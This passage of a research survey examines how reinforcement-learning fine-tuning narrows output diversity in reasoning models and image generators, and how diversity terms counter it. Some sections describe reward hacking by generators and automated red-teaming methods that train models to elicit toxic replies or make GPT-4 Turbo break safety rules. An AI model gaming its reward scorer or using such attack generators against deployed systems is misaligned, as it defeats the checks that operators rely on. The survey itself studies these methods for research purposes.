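Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues therefore propose counting only outputs that are good enough to use, in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). Their simplest measure divides the number of distinct valid outputs by the number of attempts. If a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 work and 18 of those do different things, it scores 0.18. If training raises the number of working programs to 80, of which 40 do different things, the score rises to 0.40, even though the working programs are more repetitive.

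Shypula and colleagues compared the variety of programs that models wrote for 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors on all the test inputs, and two programs counted as different if their outputs differed. Preference-tuned models produced more valid variety than the original models or those trained only by imitation, because many more of their programs worked. Among valid programs alone, they were less varied. The tuned models also did better on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

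The programming result depends partly on the measure. Shypula and colleagues also use a score based on pairs, which counts a working program and a failed one as different. A model whose outputs were half failures and half copies of one working program would score about 0.5. Tuned models' advantage could therefore partly reflect the mix of successes and failures.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing the diversity of all outputs with the diversity of correct ones. Among correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained for instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% for math, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, depending on the task. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety on this kind of measure, but a language model chose their stories over the original model's more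 than 97% of the time. That is an improvement for someone who wants one good story, but it may not be for someone who wants 20 different ones.

### Can a trained model solve fewer problems?

Variety also matters when there is a right answer, because a model that tries different approaches may eventually find one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

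$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had learned from automatically checkable rewards, such as whether the final answer was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On a math test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that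 such training makes a model find known solutions more reliably without teaching it new ones.

One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guessing. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. The trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored high on this stricter test, even when several checks all had to approve the reasoning.

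Guessing probably does not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The original model found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Another explanation is that training goes on too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math for 20 passes through the data. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

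Their explanation uses the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Training typically samples eight answers to a problem. If one of them is correct, p is probably large enough for at least one of 256 attempts to succeed almost every time; even at p = 0.01, the chance is 92%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of approaches the model tries. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. GRPO with correctness as its only reward would get no training signal from such groups. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1, which can move probability away from failed approaches.

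*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses may fall mainly on problems the original model could solve only occasionally. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training can therefore rarely reinforce the solution, while updates on easier problems keep changing the same network. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar reason why models struggle to learn to solve new problems through ordinary training.

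A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that their model had failed to solve in 256 attempts before training. After training, the model solved some of them, but it failed on a larger number of problems that it had solved before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer gain in a model that navigates mazes shown as images. Before reinforcement learning, the model never solved mazes with at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. Afterward, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

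## What happens to image generators tuned on preference scores?

Image generators trained to score highly on a preference model tend to converge on one look, often glossy, overexposed or oversaturated, even when the prompt specifies something else. Developers train them on scores that capture only part of what people want, because a program can't check whether a picture is good the way it can check a math answer against the solution.

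### How a reward trains a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action. The model's input is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. Only the finished image gets a score, and GRPO applies the advantage computed from that score to every step that produced the image.

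The usual samplers are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so their steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. Training therefore adds fresh noise at each step, and it uses fewer steps to save time. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 10 steps in training and 40 in testing, and sampled 24 images per prompt. When the scorer is a neural network, developers can instead pass the gradient of the score straight back into the generator.

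### What the scores overlook

Human-preference models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward learn from people's choices between images. An aesthetic score rates how attractive an image is, and CLIP measures how well it matches a caption. Other scores follow rules. GenEval uses an object detector to check that the right objects appear in the right number, color and position. For legibility, software reads the text in the image and computes

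$$r=\max\!\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A five-letter shop sign with one wrong letter earns 0.8, whatever the shop looks like.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on legibility alone for 600 steps, with no KL penalty. The legibility score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11.

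Preference models evaluate the whole image, but they also have flaws. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, compared four scorers with human choices between images. CLIP matched the human choice 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer models, ICT and HP, about 88%. Optimizing too far for any of these scorers damaged the images. HPS led to oversaturated colors and vertical stripes, CLIP to pixelated textures, and HP to artifacts along edges. ICT did the least harm, but its images were too smooth and lacked depth.

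GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make these flaws worse, because reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images. When He and colleagues dropped the division in the legibility task, the HPSv3 score ended at 8.32 instead of 8.11, still far below where it started.

### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use "preference mode collapse" to mean that a generator converges on a narrow look that its reward model scores highly. They count this as reward hacking because the score rises while the generator loses variety that people want.

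DivGenBench tests variety with 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, art styles, layouts and tone. Each prompt specifies a variation, such as a Rococo painting or a dimly lit scene, so a generator that produces only one style fails by not following the prompts. Most other tests of variety repeat a vague prompt and measure how much the images differ.

Each group of prompts has its own measure. For faces, it is the average similarity between face embeddings, so lower is better. Style coverage estimates the share of a collection of real paintings that the generated images come close to, relative to the share for a second set of real paintings. The layout measure compares the positions of objects in images made from the same prompt. The tone measure adds the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

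The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, from the supplement to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse*. The team trained it on HPS-v2.1 with DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to images. The last column shows results with a correction added to the reward.

| Measure | Before training | DanceGRPO | DanceGRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.278 |
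| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.205 |
| Variety of layouts | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.604 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.437 |
| HPS-v2.1, the trained score | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.319 |
| Match with caption (CLIP) | 0.315 | 0.293 | 0.311 |
| Object checks (GenEval) | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.641 |

Ordinary training reduced every kind of variety, and the variety of tone fell by more than a third. The generator also became worse at drawing the requested objects.

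The correction comes from the team's own method, D²-Align. HPS scores an image by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding $e$ of the prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, which brought it closer to human judgment. Instead of searching for such words by hand, they learn a vector $b$ that shifts the prompt's embedding:

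$$e_\pm=\mathrm{normalize}(e\pm b),\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad R=\cos(e_{\text{img}},\tilde e)$$

With ω set to 1.5, and ignoring the normalization, the shifted embedding is $e+2b$. The first stage freezes the generator and trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the generator's images. The second stage freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected score for only 20 steps.

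Raising a score can correct its bias, even though the first stage uses no human judgments of gloss or variety. This stage probably works by moving the target toward images the original generator already makes, which leaves less to gain from making them glossier. The correction would then partly anchor the generator to the original model. In the table, the corrected run gained only 0.009 on HPS, compared with 0.051 for the ordinary run, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the preserved variety may therefore come from optimizing the score less. That can't fully explain the result, though, because styles and layouts ended up more varied than before training.

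Human judgments also support the method. Twenty evaluators compared images from five models, so random voting would give each model about 20% of the votes. D²-Align got 48.2% for overall preference on ordinary prompts. On DivGenBench, the evaluators picked the model that best delivered the requested variety. For tone, D²-Align got 33.7% and the untrained FLUX got 26.7%. DanceGRPO got 10.3% and Flow-GRPO, another adaptation of GRPO, got 7.7%, so the evaluators could evidently see the collapse that the automatic measures recorded.

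### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty can limit such damage, but it also penalizes images whose scores are trustworthy. GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, tries to apply the penalty only to images whose scores look wrong.

It trains on one score, such as legibility, and uses two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, as outside judges. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the trained score, $w(\tilde R)$, and the share it beats according to each of the K judges. The difference measures how suspicious the image is:

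$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\big(\hat R_n(x)\big)$$

Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on legibility, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its U is the legibility figure minus the average of the other two, or 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests legible text on an ugly picture. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest U, at first the top 10%. This share grows by a tenth when the batch's average U is higher than in any of the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when it is lower than in all of them.

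GARDO's second change is to replace the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, and at least every 100 updates. At the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, images with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so a fixed reference keeps suppressing good images that it rarely produced. However, with replacement the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model, since each new reference allows the generator to move further. In the legibility task, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the trained score from 0.92 to 0.96 but slightly lowered HPSv3, from 9.75 to 9.51.

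The third change rewards variety. For each image, GARDO finds the nearest neighbor in its group, using embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. The cosine distance to that neighbor, $d_i$, then multiplies the advantage, but only if the advantage is positive:

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}}=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Adding a bonus for unusual images would be simpler than multiplying the advantage by distance, but riskier. A garbled image is often unlike everything else in its group. If its advantage is −0.5 and it earns a bonus of 0.8, the total is +0.3 and training reinforces it. Multiplying by distance can't make a negative advantage positive, and it needs no weight to balance two scores on different scales. If two good images each have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.4 and 0.05, their advantages become 0.4 and 0.05,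 so the more isolated image counts eight times as much.

He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the advantage, but the formula as written usually shrinks it. Their diversity figure of about 22 for the original model appears to be a percentage, which would mean an average distance of 0.22 between two images, and an image's nearest neighbor is even closer. Good images then lose most of their advantage while bad images keep all of theirs, so the updates mainly move the model away from bad images. That may itself help preserve variety.

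The table gives results for two separate training tasks. Neither PickScore nor HPSv3 played any part in training.

| Run | Trained score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (objects) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text: GRPO without penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text: GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
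| Objects: GRPO without penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Objects: GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Objects: GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Objects: GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned nearly as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage, but on the object task its final PickScore and HPSv3 were still below the original model's. Training with an ordinary KL penalty preserved quality better but was slower. He and colleagues also report aesthetic and ImageReward results as unseen scores, but these are not fully independent because the same two scorers determine where the penalty applies. The diversity measure is not fully independent either, because it uses the same vision model as the diversity multiplier.

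Generators trained on prompts with one to nine objects got better at drawing ten, which is hard to explain as score chasing. The original model succeeded at ten objects 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training with GRPO without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

He and colleagues also tried adding the judges' scores to the reward, with weights of 0.8 for legibility and 0.1 for each judge, but legibility then improved much more slowly. Using the judges only to decide which images to penalize avoids that conflict, since the generator is not directly rewarded for raising their scores.

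GARDO does not preserve diversity with every algorithm. With DiffusionNFT, a quite different training method, it raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57. Without a penalty, DiffusionNFT's diversity was lower still, at 11.78.

### Several scores with different ceilings

GARDO trains on a single score. Many developers want to raise several at once, and Ba and colleagues argue that the usual way of doing so invites hacking. They write the standard loss as

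$$\mathcal L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where C is one target for every prompt. But prompts differ in how high a good image can score. If the best honest picture of a gray wall scores 0.6 and the best mountain landscape scores 0.9, a target of 0.9 can only be reached for the wall by exploiting the scorer. In a check with 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the range of rewards did differ from prompt to prompt.

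The loss pushes every reward upward without limit. The constant C is not really the cause, because it disappears from the gradient. Prompt-specific targets add a stopping point. Ba and colleagues also offer a proof that a shared target causes hacking, but it depends heavily on their definitions. They define the ceiling as the highest reward of any acceptable image, so an image above it is unacceptable by definition. Experiments would have to show whether training reaches such images.

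Pareto-guided optimal transport first has the generator make 50 images for each prompt and scores each image with all the reward models. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier, which is the target for that prompt.

During training, the method matches new, dominated images to frontier points. Optimal transport finds the matching with the lowest total squared distance between reward vectors, and the generator learns to reduce that distance. If the frontier has points at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and the new images score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), each image moves toward the nearer point, which improves both of its scores. If both images moved toward the average of the two points, (0.7, 0.7), each image's higher score would fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

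Every 100 steps, the method also uses GPT-4o to check sample images for early signs of the damage typical of each scorer. If GPT-4o finds any, the method drops that scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In the main run, it dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. After step 800, training used only ICT and HP and took its targets from newly generated images, so the frontier could keep improving. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o's judgments of whether hacking had occurred matched those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

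Average scores can hide hacking because a large gain on one score can outweigh losses on others. Ba and colleagues therefore measure the share of images that beat the original model's image on every score (the joint domination rate) and the share that are worse on every score (the joint collapse rate). The table lists the weights in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP (%) | Better on all four (%) | Worse on all four (%) |
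|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Weighted sum, 4:4:1:1 | 29.5 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

If each score were an independent coin flip, 25% of images would improve on both of two scores and about 6% on all four. Every method in the table does better than that, but the best one improved all four scores for only about one image in six. The first column favors the new method because ICT and HP are the two scorers it kept, while the weighted sums combined all four. On CLIP alone, the new method's images scored higher than the original model's only 43.6% of the time.

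Ten human annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method to the original model 76% of the time and to the 2:3:2:3 sum 80% of the time. They preferred it to training on HP alone only 61% of the time, so choosing one good scorer gave much of the benefit.

Pareto targets suit images better than tasks with a clear primary aim. When Li, Woo and colleagues tried this method on math with a brevity reward, it collapsed to guessing. A short wrong answer scores (0, 1) on correctness and brevity, and a long correct one scores (1, 0), so neither dominates the other. Unless some sampled answer is both short and correct, both belong on the frontier, and the method doesn't favor the correct one. The joint rates don't measure variety, so a generator could do well on them by repeating one excellent image for each prompt.

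### Rewarding a set of images

All the scores discussed so far rate images one at a time, so a tenth copy of a good image gets the same score as the first. Several teams have instead tried rewards that depend on a whole set of images.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the images made for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of images and $n_k$ is the size of the image's cluster. If 16 images form clusters of 12 and 4, the bonuses are 1.15 and 2. GARDO avoids this additive design. An image alone in its cluster gets the largest bonus, even if it looks different because it is broken.

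Their second change concerns timing. They found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the finished images, because those steps settle the composition. The usual KL penalty for one step of length Δt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\|\bar x_\theta-\bar x_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

where $\bar x_\theta$ and $\bar x_{\text{ref}}$ are the average next images under the trained and reference models, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise. The noise is greatest early on, so the penalty is weakest just when it matters most for variety. DiverseGRPO drops the denominator, applies the penalty to the first four steps, and leaves the later steps free to improve details.

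Across three combinations of generator and reward, DiverseGRPO raised the main measure of variety by 14% to 19% over Flow-GRPO, with slightly higher quality scores. But Liu, Huang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty because the penalty slows learning, and this omission favors DiverseGRPO in the comparison. The results also rely on automatic scores, and the main measure of variety uses DreamSim, the same similarity model used to form clusters in training.

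*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* takes the comparison with real images as the reward. In it, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of image features in the generated (g) and real (r) sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

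A lower FID is better, and a generator that repeats itself scores worse because its images have the wrong covariance, even if each one looks good. FID normally needs 50,000 images and gives one number for all of them, so it provides little information about any particular image. Li, Xu and colleagues keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones from the same classes, and recompute the FID. The 50 new images share the negative of this FID as their reward. Training uses only the best quarter of these 50-image sets and refreshes the pool every 10 steps.

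Tuning SiT, a generator that draws objects from the labeled classes of ImageNet, with FID as the reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77 after 450 steps. That drop is unsurprising, but a similar distance based on another vision model, DINOv2, also fell, from 230 to 165. Training on ImageReward, which scores single images, instead raised FID to 34.26 and filled the pictures with rainbow patterns.

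However, the gain appeared mostly with the random sampler used in training. FID hardly improved with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. To get around this, Li, Xu and colleagues used the same reward to choose weights for averaging eight saved copies of another generator, but this reduced its FID only from 3.74 to 3.52. The approach also needs real images that represent what the generator should produce, which are easy to find for ImageNet but not for every prompt a user might write.

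In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a term to each image's reward that penalizes drift of the overall distribution from the original generator's output. At the same peak reward, this gave up to 29% more diversity than KL-penalized training.

A designer who knows which variants should appear can reward coverage directly. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score each image on several axes, one per desired mode, and reward a set of k images by

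$$G_k=\sum_{d}w_d\max_{i\le k}\,r_d(x_i)$$

Taking the set's best score on each axis before summing across axes rewards variety. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue, and another scores the reverse. Together they earn 1.8, while two red images earn only 1.0. Summing within each image first would give every image 1.0, so a set with both colors would score no higher than a set with one. In the simplest version of the method, an image gets credit on an axis only if it has the highest score in the set, and the credit equals its lead over the runner-up.

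If each image belongs to exactly one mode, and mode d has probability $q_d$, a set of k images contains that mode with probability $1-(1-q_d)^k$. This is the pass@k formula again. With equal weights and k above 1, the expected reward is highest when all modes are equally likely. With k = 1, the expected reward is the same for any distribution over the modes, so scoring images one at a time gives the generator no incentive to cover more modes.

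Onoda and colleagues applied this to the perceived race of people in pictures of occupations, using five categories. Their fairness score is 1 when the categories appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. As measured by a vision-language model not used in training, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.64. A GRPO variant that counts category labels reached 0.39. Image quality scores did not fall. On FLUX.1-dev, the fairness score rose only from 0.12 to 0.29.

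These scores pool images from 200 prompts, and the improvement within a single prompt was smaller. All five categories appeared in 19% of batches of 16 images, up from 9% before training. A generator that gave each category equal probability would produce all five in 86% of batches. Pooling can hide this because different occupations may lean toward different groups. Onoda and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories are crude, that all the evaluators were automatic, and that the method covers only modes that are defined in advance and that the generator already sometimes produces.

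### A comparison with conflicting results

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, ran GARDO and DiverseGRPO alongside their own method, DRIFT. DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps a group of similar ones, which removes extreme rewards. It adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps. It also computes an advantage for each image's distance from the rest of its group and adds this to the ordinary advantage.

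Liu, Li and colleagues claim to prove that this diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They build on a classic result about bonuses equal to the change in some quantity, called a potential, from one step to the next. Over a whole run, these bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the final potential doesn't depend on what the generator produced. In DRIFT, the final potential is the diversity of the finished image, so the reward can change which image is best, as it must to be of much use.

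The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Distance is the average dissimilarity between images, as measured by DreamSim, which DRIFT also uses in training. The Vendi score is the effective number of distinct images.

| Method | PickScore training: distance | PickScore training: Vendi | HPSv2 training: distance | HPSv2 training: Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.647 | 72.7 |
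| GRPO | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.387 | 33.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.403 | 35.7 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 43.1 | 0.410 | 31.7 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.407 | 31.5 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.446 | 39.0 |

DRIFT also reached the highest trained reward in both settings, but even DRIFT lost more than a quarter of the original distance and about 40% or more of the Vendi score. The GARDO results conflict with the GRPO runs in the GARDO paper, where diversity on the same generator stayed level or rose.

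The choice of reward probably explains much of the difference. He et al. trained this generator on legibility and object checks, which are mostly unaffected by style, while PickScore and HPSv2 score an image's overall appearance and so favor some styles over others. The two papers also measure diversity differently, and teams often tune their own method more carefully than competing ones. With HPSv2, the ranking depends on the diversity measure. GARDO and DiverseGRPO produced slightly more varied images than plain GRPO by average distance, but less varied ones by Vendi score.

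## How do diversity terms work, and what do they gain?

A diversity term rewards an output for differing from other outputs, as in GARDO and DiverseGRPO for images. Designers choose which outputs to compare and how the comparison affects the reward. These choices largely determine whether the generator produces more outputs that are good or just more that are unusual.

### What to compare, and how to count it

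The simplest term compares an output with the others in its batch. If d measures the distance between two outputs, output i in a batch of G gets

$$d_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

This term has no memory. A generator that wrote the same eight very different questions at every step would earn full marks. Comparing each output with a store M of earlier ones prevents that:

$$d_i=1-\max_{y\in M}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y)$$

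When a diversity term compares new outputs with a store of past ones, each output lowers the value of later ones that resemble it. This moves the generator off each peak it finds, much as the discriminator does in a GAN. If the store keeps every output, the generator also gains nothing by returning to an old peak.

A third kind of term scores a set of n outputs jointly, for example by

$$d(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{\text{number of different kinds among } y_1,\dots,y_n}{n}$$

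Every member of the set can then share the score, whether or not it added anything new.

The table shows four ways to combine a diversity term with a quality score R. Both lie between 0 and 1, the weight λ is 0.5, and c counts earlier outputs of the same kind.

| Use | Formula | Useless, unusual (R = 0, d = 1) | Good, common (R = 1, d = 0.2) | Good, unusual (R = 1, d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | R + λd | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
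| Subtracted | R − λ(1 − d) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Multiplied | R · d | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Filter | R if c < m, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 1 |

Adding a bonus for difference and subtracting a penalty for similarity are equivalent in GRPO, because the two rows differ by a constant 0.5, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. With multiplication or the filter, a useless output gets no reward, however unusual it is. But multiplication requires quality scores that never fall below zero. If a useless output scored −1, it would receive −1 when unusual and −0.2 when common, so common useless outputs would score higher than unusual ones.

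*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes diversity, measured by entropy, while treating quality as a constraint.

### Generators that write test prompts

DeepMind's generator of "invisible" questions had a penalty for drifting from the reference model but no diversity term. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used one in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, where they trained a small language model to write prompts that would make a larger one, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. One reward term was a classifier's confidence that the reply was harmful. The other, the diversity term, was based on the distances between embeddings of the prompts in a batch.

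In two runs with both terms, an average of 31% of replies were toxic, compared with less than 1% when GPT-2-xl wrote without such prompts. Without the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you". None of them drew a toxic reply, whereas the "invisible" questions had worked. The generator may have found a flaw in the classifiers that supplied its reward, or it may have become stuck.

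The diversity term prevented total collapse, but in the examples that Casper and colleagues print, each generator still used a small vocabulary and kept to a few topics. The diversity term also couldn't make up for a bad primary reward. In one version of a second experiment, meant to elicit false statements, the reward came from a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. The generator learned to elicit nonsense, which the classifier reliably labeled false.

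Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compared each new prompt x with all the prompts that the generator had written during training. Apart from the KL penalty, their reward was

$$R_{\text{toxic}}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)-\lambda_1\,\text{Self-BLEU}(x,M)-\lambda_2\sum_{x'\in M}\cos(e_x,e_{x'})$$

The second term is an entropy bonus, which favors prompts that the generator currently finds unlikely. The third penalizes shared word sequences, and the fourth penalizes similar meaning. The KL penalty serves to discourage gibberish. (As printed, the last term adds similarities instead of averaging them, so it would grow with the store unless the program rescaled it.)

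When the task was to extend movie reviews, the new terms increased variety without reducing the share of toxic replies. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they increased both variety and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helped there because effective prompts were harder to find.

In their tests, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased diversity of meaning but not of wording. Penalizing shared word sequences increased both, and all three terms together gave the most diversity. A higher sampling temperature helped less. A stronger KL penalty also increased diversity but reduced success.

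The method also outperformed a diversity term that Hong and colleagues attribute to Casper and colleagues. Hong and colleagues say this term rewards varied replies, but Casper and colleagues say they compared the prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence that a memory works better than a comparison within the batch.

The method found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes against a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid toxic language. The four replies printed in the paper are mostly confused refusals, including one that denies college football is a real activity. A reader might call them unhelpful or condescending but would hardly call them hateful, so the classifier probably misclassified some of the 196.

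### Building variety into the task

Instead of relying only on a bonus for novelty, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave the generator thousands of different goals. A language model wrote a yes-or-no question for each goal, and the probability of "yes" measured whether a reply met it. The generator made several attempts at each goal in a row and earned

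$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{different}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term keeps the first attempt close to a sample prompt for that goal, so that varied goals lead to varied prompts. The difference term compares each later attempt with the most similar earlier one in the same sequence. One version compares only style, after removing the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. The length term discourages adding arbitrary text, which was an easy way to make attempts look different. It never falls below 0.5, since a factor near zero would hinder learning.

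The table gives results for a task in which the generator tried to make GPT-4 Turbo break safety rules. Each trained method's figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals and example term | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
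| The same, plus difference from past attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing only style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new terms recovered much of the lost variety but lowered the success rate by 7 to 17 percentage points. The comparison with the novelty rewards is less certain, because their success rate had a margin of ±0.42. Beutel and colleagues note that those prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity score.

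The goal-specific reward contributed less than the table suggests. In this task, the success term averaged two scores, one for meeting the specific goal and one from a general classifier of unsafe text. Judged by the specific goals, the version without repeated attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, and the versions with repeated attempts 3%. Although the four main terms were multiplied together, the success term was itself an average, so the generator could earn it mostly through the easier score, the one from the general classifier.

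In a second task, only the goal-specific score measured success. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, while overall diversity fell slightly, from 0.23 to about 0.20. Diversity of style fell more, from 0.78 to between 0.50 and 0.62. Varied goals seem to work best when no general score offers an easier way to earn the reward.

### Filters for molecules

Drug designers want candidates with different structures, not just many variants of one good molecule. A molecule's scaffold is its core of rings and the links between them, without the side groups. A diversity filter counts how often the generator has produced each scaffold. Once the count reaches a limit m, further molecules with that scaffold earn nothing:

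$$\tilde R(y)=\begin{cases}R(y) & \text{if } c(\text{scaffold of } y)<m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Counting scaffolds addresses a weakness seen with MARA, which found more high-scoring molecules on one task but fewer structurally different groups.

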